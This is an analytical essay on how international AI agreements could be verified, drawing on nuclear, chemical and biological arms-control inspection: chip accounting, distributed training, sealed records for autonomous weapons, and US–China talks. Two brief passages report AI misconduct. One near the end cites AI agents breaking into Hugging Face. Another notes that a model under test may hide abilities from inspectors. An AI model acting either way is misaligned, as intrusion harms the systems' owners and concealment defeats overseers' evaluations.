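All but ten countries have promised in treaties not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors check these promises. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has, including fuel for power stations, and where it keeps it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the declared sites, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings, and use surveillance equipment to monitor the sites between visits.

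The accounting works like a bank statement. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 left. If the inspectors measure 505, the plant has to explain the missing 15 kilograms. Some of it may be stuck in pipes, and some may be measurement error, so the inspectors need to know how precise their instruments are before they accuse anyone.

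This method can't find material that a country never declared. The IAEA used to concentrate on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite this system. Many countries have since accepted additional agreements that make it much easier for the agency to investigate suspicious undeclared sites. To find those sites, it relies partly on satellite images and tips from national intelligence agencies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and that IAEA inspectors later confirmed the violation.

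The United States and the Soviet Union at first used satellites to count each other's missiles. Under later treaties they also declared the number and location of their weapons and let the other side's inspectors check. The first START treaty let inspectors stay at certain sites around the clock and examine every vehicle large enough to hold a restricted item. To detect nuclear tests, an international network of 300 stations monitors the ground, sea and air for waves from explosions and samples the air for the particles they release.

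Baker reports that the strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but successful cheating would not appear in the record, and there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If inspectors caught three cheats out of three, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 37%, because a system with that rate would catch all three 5% of the time.

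Verification also lasts only as long as both sides allow it. Russia halted US inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but each had lost much of its ability to check the other's compliance.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and its own inspectors, who routinely visit declared sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which can cover sites the other country never declared. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because the request amounts to a public accusation. But the inspectors have investigated alleged attacks, and Syria lost some of its membership rights after it used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate.

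The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspection or verification. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly developed biological weapons until defectors revealed the programme. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a physical reason why the treaty is hard to verify. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Talks on a verification protocol failed, partly because of disputes about commercial secrets.

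AI chips, like fermenters, have both civilian and military uses. The same data center can train a medical model and then a military one, and nobody can tell from the outside which it is training.

### Detecting a violation in time

No inspection system catches every violation. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, set a more achievable standard, which Mittelsteadt quotes in his report on AI verification. A country should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and deny the other side any benefit from it. A system that missed a few undeclared rifles could still meet this standard, but one that detected every violation a year too late would fail it. Mittelsteadt adds that even a weaker system can be useful, because a government that isn't sure it will escape detection may decide not to cheat.

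Inspectors rarely have time to visit everything, so they often choose sites at random. Suppose a country declares 100 data centres and breaks the rules at five of them, and inspectors visit 20. The first of the five has an 80 in 100 chance of being among the sites they skip. If they skip it, the second has a 79 in 99 chance of escaping too, and so on. The chance that the inspectors visit at least one of the five is therefore:

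1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) ≈ 0.68

Inspectors would have to visit 45 sites to raise the chance of catching the country from 68% to 95%. If they instead visited 20 random sites every year, they would have a 97% chance of reaching at least one of the five violating sites within three years. But three years would be far too slow if the violation took three months. The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit. If they miss half of the violations at the sites they visit, the chance of catching the country in a single round of 20 visits falls from 68% to 41%.

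The calculation's most important assumption is that the list of sites is complete. If the country moves its illegal work to an undeclared building, inspectors would have no chance of finding it even if they visited all 100 declared sites.

### Three possible rules for AI

How far these methods apply to AI depends on what a treaty forbids. The table compares a cap on large training runs, a ban on AI firing weapons, and a ban on covertly using AI to persuade another country's voters.

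| Rule | Physical sign | What an inspector would examine | Time to detect compared with time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | Thousands of chips, with their heat and power use | Number of chips, records of their use, repeats of some of the work | Detection possible before the run ends, since it may take months |
| Ban on AI firing weapons | The weapon is visible, but not who or what controls it | Firing system and its software, sealed records of attacks | Usually after the attack, though large test programmes might reveal the weapon earlier |
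| Ban on covert AI persuasion of foreign voters | None that distinguishes it from ordinary computer use | Accounts, messages and the campaign's own logs, if anyone can find them | Often after the vote, if at all |

### Finding and counting the chips

A cap on training runs is the easiest of the three to verify. Suppose a banned run needs 20,000 chips, each using 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. The run would use 30 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest looking for such sites by using satellites to detect cooling equipment and heat, and by checking electricity use, chip imports and large payments to chip makers. A determined government could hide the data centre by putting it underground, pumping its heat into a lake, or building it inside a power plant, where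 heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking AI chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and track where they go. This is similar to nuclear material accounting. Inspectors could start now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

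Chips might eventually be able to report their location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. However, anyone who extracts the key can use it to reply from another device near the server and move the real chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

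Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are used for. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator declares how they were used, and inspectors confirm 6.9 million, leaving 300,000 unexplained. If a banned training run needs 20 million chip-hours, the unexplained hours at this data centre are too few, since even a year of such gaps adds up to only 3.6 million. But ten data centres with the same gap would have 36 million unexplained chip-hours in a year, which would be more than enough if they could work together on one model.

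This is why Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites and could force inspectors to watch even fairly small data centres. One remedy is to limit how fast data can flow between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside it. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers to customers, but not the huge volume of data that groups of chips must exchange to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

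Confirming the declared work is harder. Inspectors could repeat a random part of a declared training run and check whether they get the same result. They would need a data centre that both countries trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve. They conclude that verifying many AI agreements is probably feasible, even soon, if governments want it enough to open their data centres to inspectors. But most of the mechanisms they discuss still need years of research.

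### Lessons from the nuclear record

Baker also finds that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles to countries accepting such inspections would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles. He roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

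Baker recommends starting with a limited system that countries can expand quickly. Nuclear inspectors first checked only research reactors and later all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union tried out inspections on medium-range missiles before extending them to the more important long-range ones.

The comparison has weaknesses, which Baker partly acknowledges. Governments accepted the cost and intrusion of nuclear inspections because they feared nuclear war, whereas AI security was a fairly low priority for them when he wrote. His optimism also applies only to AI that needs large numbers of specialised chips, and it depends on someone inventing ways to check those chips without exposing the data on them.

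*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not gone through formal peer review, proposes six largely separate layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips to record what they do. Another intercepts the data passing between chips, and a third checks whether measurements such as power use match the declared work. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

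A cheat would have to defeat all six layers. If each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it 98% of the time. But cheats will probably be able to circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make much more progress. The three human layers need little preparation, and by the same calculation they would expose 88% of violations. But they could easily fail together, because a government that shares its secret only with a small, loyal team might defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the foreign spies. Keeping the team small is harder for large training runs, which need many engineers, any of whom might talk.

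### Who gave the order to fire

A ban on AI firing weapons is harder to verify than a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, because the forbidden part is software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that the broader ban would be straightforward to check, since most such vehicles have no room for a crew. But many governments want to keep remotely controlled drones. A drone that can already find and follow targets, and needs a person only to approve the attack, might become fully autonomous with the change of a software setting.

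Mittelsteadt names complexity, invisibility and secrecy as the obstacles to inspecting such weapons, and proposes inspecting only the parts that show whether AI could fire them. Inspectors would divide a drone into "verification zones", which they may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which they would assume contain AI. The system that releases the weapons would be in a verification zone, and inspectors would trace where its instructions come from. The drone passes if an instruction to fire can come only from a radio link to a human operator and inspectors can see the whole route. It fails if such an instruction can come from a quarantine zone.

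A small program between the zones, which Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint, could let some instructions through and stop others. For example, it might accept a target's coordinates from a navigation AI but refuse an order to fire. Inspectors could read such a program far more easily than the rest of the drone's software. Mittelsteadt concedes that the parts of existing weapons are often too interconnected to separate this way, so armies might have to wait for new designs. Opening some of the software to inspectors could also make it easier for an enemy to hack.

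Inspectors could check a weapon's firing system for specialised AI chips instead of reading its software. If the system has none and isn't connected to a part that does, AI probably doesn't control it. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first check, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly. A large military vehicle may need the speed of specialised chips, but a small drone may not.

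The army could change the software the day after an inspection. To detect this, inspectors could compute a hash of the approved code, the same kind of short fingerprint that makes tampering with a log detectable, and compare it with a new one on a later visit. Mittelsteadt imagines a device that does this regularly and broadcasts the result. The inspectors would have to be sure that the device reads the code the drone is actually running and not an old copy kept to satisfy them. They would also have to approve every legitimate update, because each one would change the hash. Mittelsteadt also suggests measuring the faint radiation that electronics give off as they run, since an unexpected change might mean that someone has altered the program.

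Gubrud and Altmann think it is virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. They propose checking each attack instead, using records that show a human ordered it. When an operator fires, the system saves what was on the operator's screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The army keeps this record. A sealed device on the console, which they call a "glass box" because its design is public, stores only a hash of the record and the time of the command. A second glass box on the weapon receives the same hash and records the time when the weapon fires.

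Inspectors collect the hashes periodically. The hashes are meaningless strings of characters, so they reveal nothing about the army's tactics. If someone later alleges that a machine chose to attack a convoy, the army can hand over its record of that attack, and the inspectors can check that it matches the hash. If the console's glass box recorded the order at 14:03:07, that order could have caused a shot at 14:03:09 but not one at 14:03:05.

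The problem under Nitze's standard is that this detects a violation only after the weapon has fired. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, reply that the risk of exposure should be enough to deter governments, especially when combined with routine inspections and intelligence. They also argue that an army would have to test powerful autonomous weapons extensively before relying on them, and would struggle to hide tests on that scale. The testing argument is plausible for a swarm designed to destroy an enemy's fleet, but less convincing for a cheap drone. A government losing a war might also care little what inspectors say afterwards.

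The records also can't show how much the human contributed to an order or whether an AI influenced it. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to judge targets without relying on a machine's assessment. A sealed video of a hand pressing a button can establish that a human gave the order, but it looks the same whether the officer studied the image for ten minutes or just did what the software recommended. The judges in Dane County always made the final decision about bail, yet the formula's recommendations still changed some of their decisions.

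### Persuasion without a site to inspect

Covert persuasion requires almost no facilities that inspectors could visit. A single computer that writes one comment every ten seconds produces 8,640 a day, about five times as many as the Zurich researchers posted on Reddit in four months. It draws little power and could be in any office or bedroom. A government that uses a foreign company's chatbot to write the comments doesn't need its own computer capable of running AI.

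Inspectors could sample social media accounts instead of buildings. Suppose a million accounts discuss an election, and a foreign government secretly uses AI to run 500 of them. A random sample of 1,000 accounts has only a 39% chance of including any of the 500. The inspectors would then have to recognise that account as AI-run, which is difficult if its posts are short. They would also have to find out which government controls it, and they couldn't learn that from the posts. The sample wouldn't include private conversations.

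A treaty could make verification a little easier by banning covert attempts to influence voters, whether or not they succeed. If it banned governments from running undisclosed AI accounts in another country's election, investigators wouldn't have to show that the accounts changed anyone's vote. A ban on successful persuasion would also require that proof, which would be hard to get because the campaign could have reached any voter, leaving no unexposed group for comparison.

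Some campaigns would still come to light through platforms, intelligence agencies or people who had worked on them. This is roughly how the world learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme. But detection would often come too late. If evidence emerges six months after an election, the winner is already in office, though other countries can still impose sanctions and perhaps discourage the next attempt.

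### More assurance can expose more secrets

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests.

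Daley, who tells this story, points out that neither number came from the science. Suppose instruments record 100 ambiguous tremors a year, one of which is a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 7% chance. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but some doubt would remain. Each government had to decide how much doubt it could accept and how much spying it would tolerate to reduce that doubt.

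He argues that AI makes this bargain worse. To confirm that a country's training runs stay below a limit, inspectors may want to know how many chips it has, how it connects them, and when it uses them. From this, a rival can also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis and which sites do secret work. If the country restricts what inspectors see, opponents of the treaty can use the remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which again increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis doesn't necessarily help, because a tool that can find a hidden training run in a table of power readings can find other secrets in it too.

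Proposals that came before Daley's essay offer a partial answer. Baker wants methods that check a chip without revealing the data on it, and Baker and colleagues suggest verifying only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, to leave smaller ones alone. A system could also report to inspectors only whether a data centre stayed under the cap. This would reveal far less than a monthly chart of activity, on which a jump from 40% to 95% use would show when a company began training its next model.

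An inspector who may choose the questions could work out the level of use from yes-or-no answers by asking whether it was above 50%, then above 75%, then above 62%, halving the range each time. Seven answers would be enough to find the figure to within one percentage point. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance. Daley similarly wants experts to test how much a system leaks when someone asks repeatedly and combines the answers with other sources. He also wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. He thinks these measures would slow the cycle of suspicion but not stop it.

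Daley also worries that inspectors might discover a banned training run too late, after the model is finished and its owners have copied it. A ship or missile that breaks a treaty can be scrapped, but a finished model fits on a few disks. He therefore wants checks during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that both sides agree on beforehand.

### What inspectors don't have to predict

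Inspectors could enforce a treaty that caps AI training even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can reliably foresee what advanced AI will do, because they would count chips and hours rather than predict a model's behavior. Anyone who also accepts his claim that nobody can guarantee the safety of any large training run has a good reason to want a cap, and the complete logs he recommends would help inspectors enforce it.

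His argument is a bigger problem for the people who choose the cap. To judge how much computing a dangerous model needs, they have to predict capabilities, and they have to keep revising their answer. If developers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then in three years a training run at the cap will produce a model that would take eight times as much computing today. Daley adds that developers can give a model new abilities by letting it reason for longer when it answers, without any new training run for inspectors to detect. Baker and colleagues likewise accept that proving a country followed a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule made anyone safer.

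A treaty could limit what models can do instead of how much computing power goes into them. Each country would then want to test the other's models. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that would run only code both sides had approved. Inspectors could use it to confirm that a model was the one in use and to test it without being able to steal it. But this only shows that inspectors tested the right model. The test can still miss an ability that nobody thought to look for or that the model hides, and Yampolskiy's objection applies in full to those abilities.

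Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system both countries trust could examine secret models and report only whether the models comply. This would solve much of the secrecy problem, but the two countries would have to agree on how to check that system, which raises Yampolskiy's worry about who monitors the monitor.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have started to talk about AI, but not yet about verification. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these arrangements as voluntary confidence-building measures with no means of verification or enforcement.

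Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement ("SI" means "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

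Inspectors couldn't verify the agreement as Bessent described it, because it doesn't define "major" or "involved". An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in an hour, at about seven seconds each, is certainly involved, but the two governments would have to decide whether that much involvement satisfies the agreement. Until they did, sealed records of the kind Gubrud and Altmann propose couldn't show whether anyone had broken the rule.

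The incident channel might also require evidence that both sides trust. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington would want to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered it. A tamper-evident log could show what the agents did and what instructions they received through the logged system, but it couldn't rule out an order given some other way.

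In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls a formal treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Researchers are preparing for the possibility anyway. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the US and China can cooperate, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its word.

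Daley thinks scientists should start testing verification methods together before governments settle their positions. An international group of experts did this for nuclear tests, and its work later became part of the test ban treaty's verification system. That took two decades. He wants the AI version to work in short cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises that measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.
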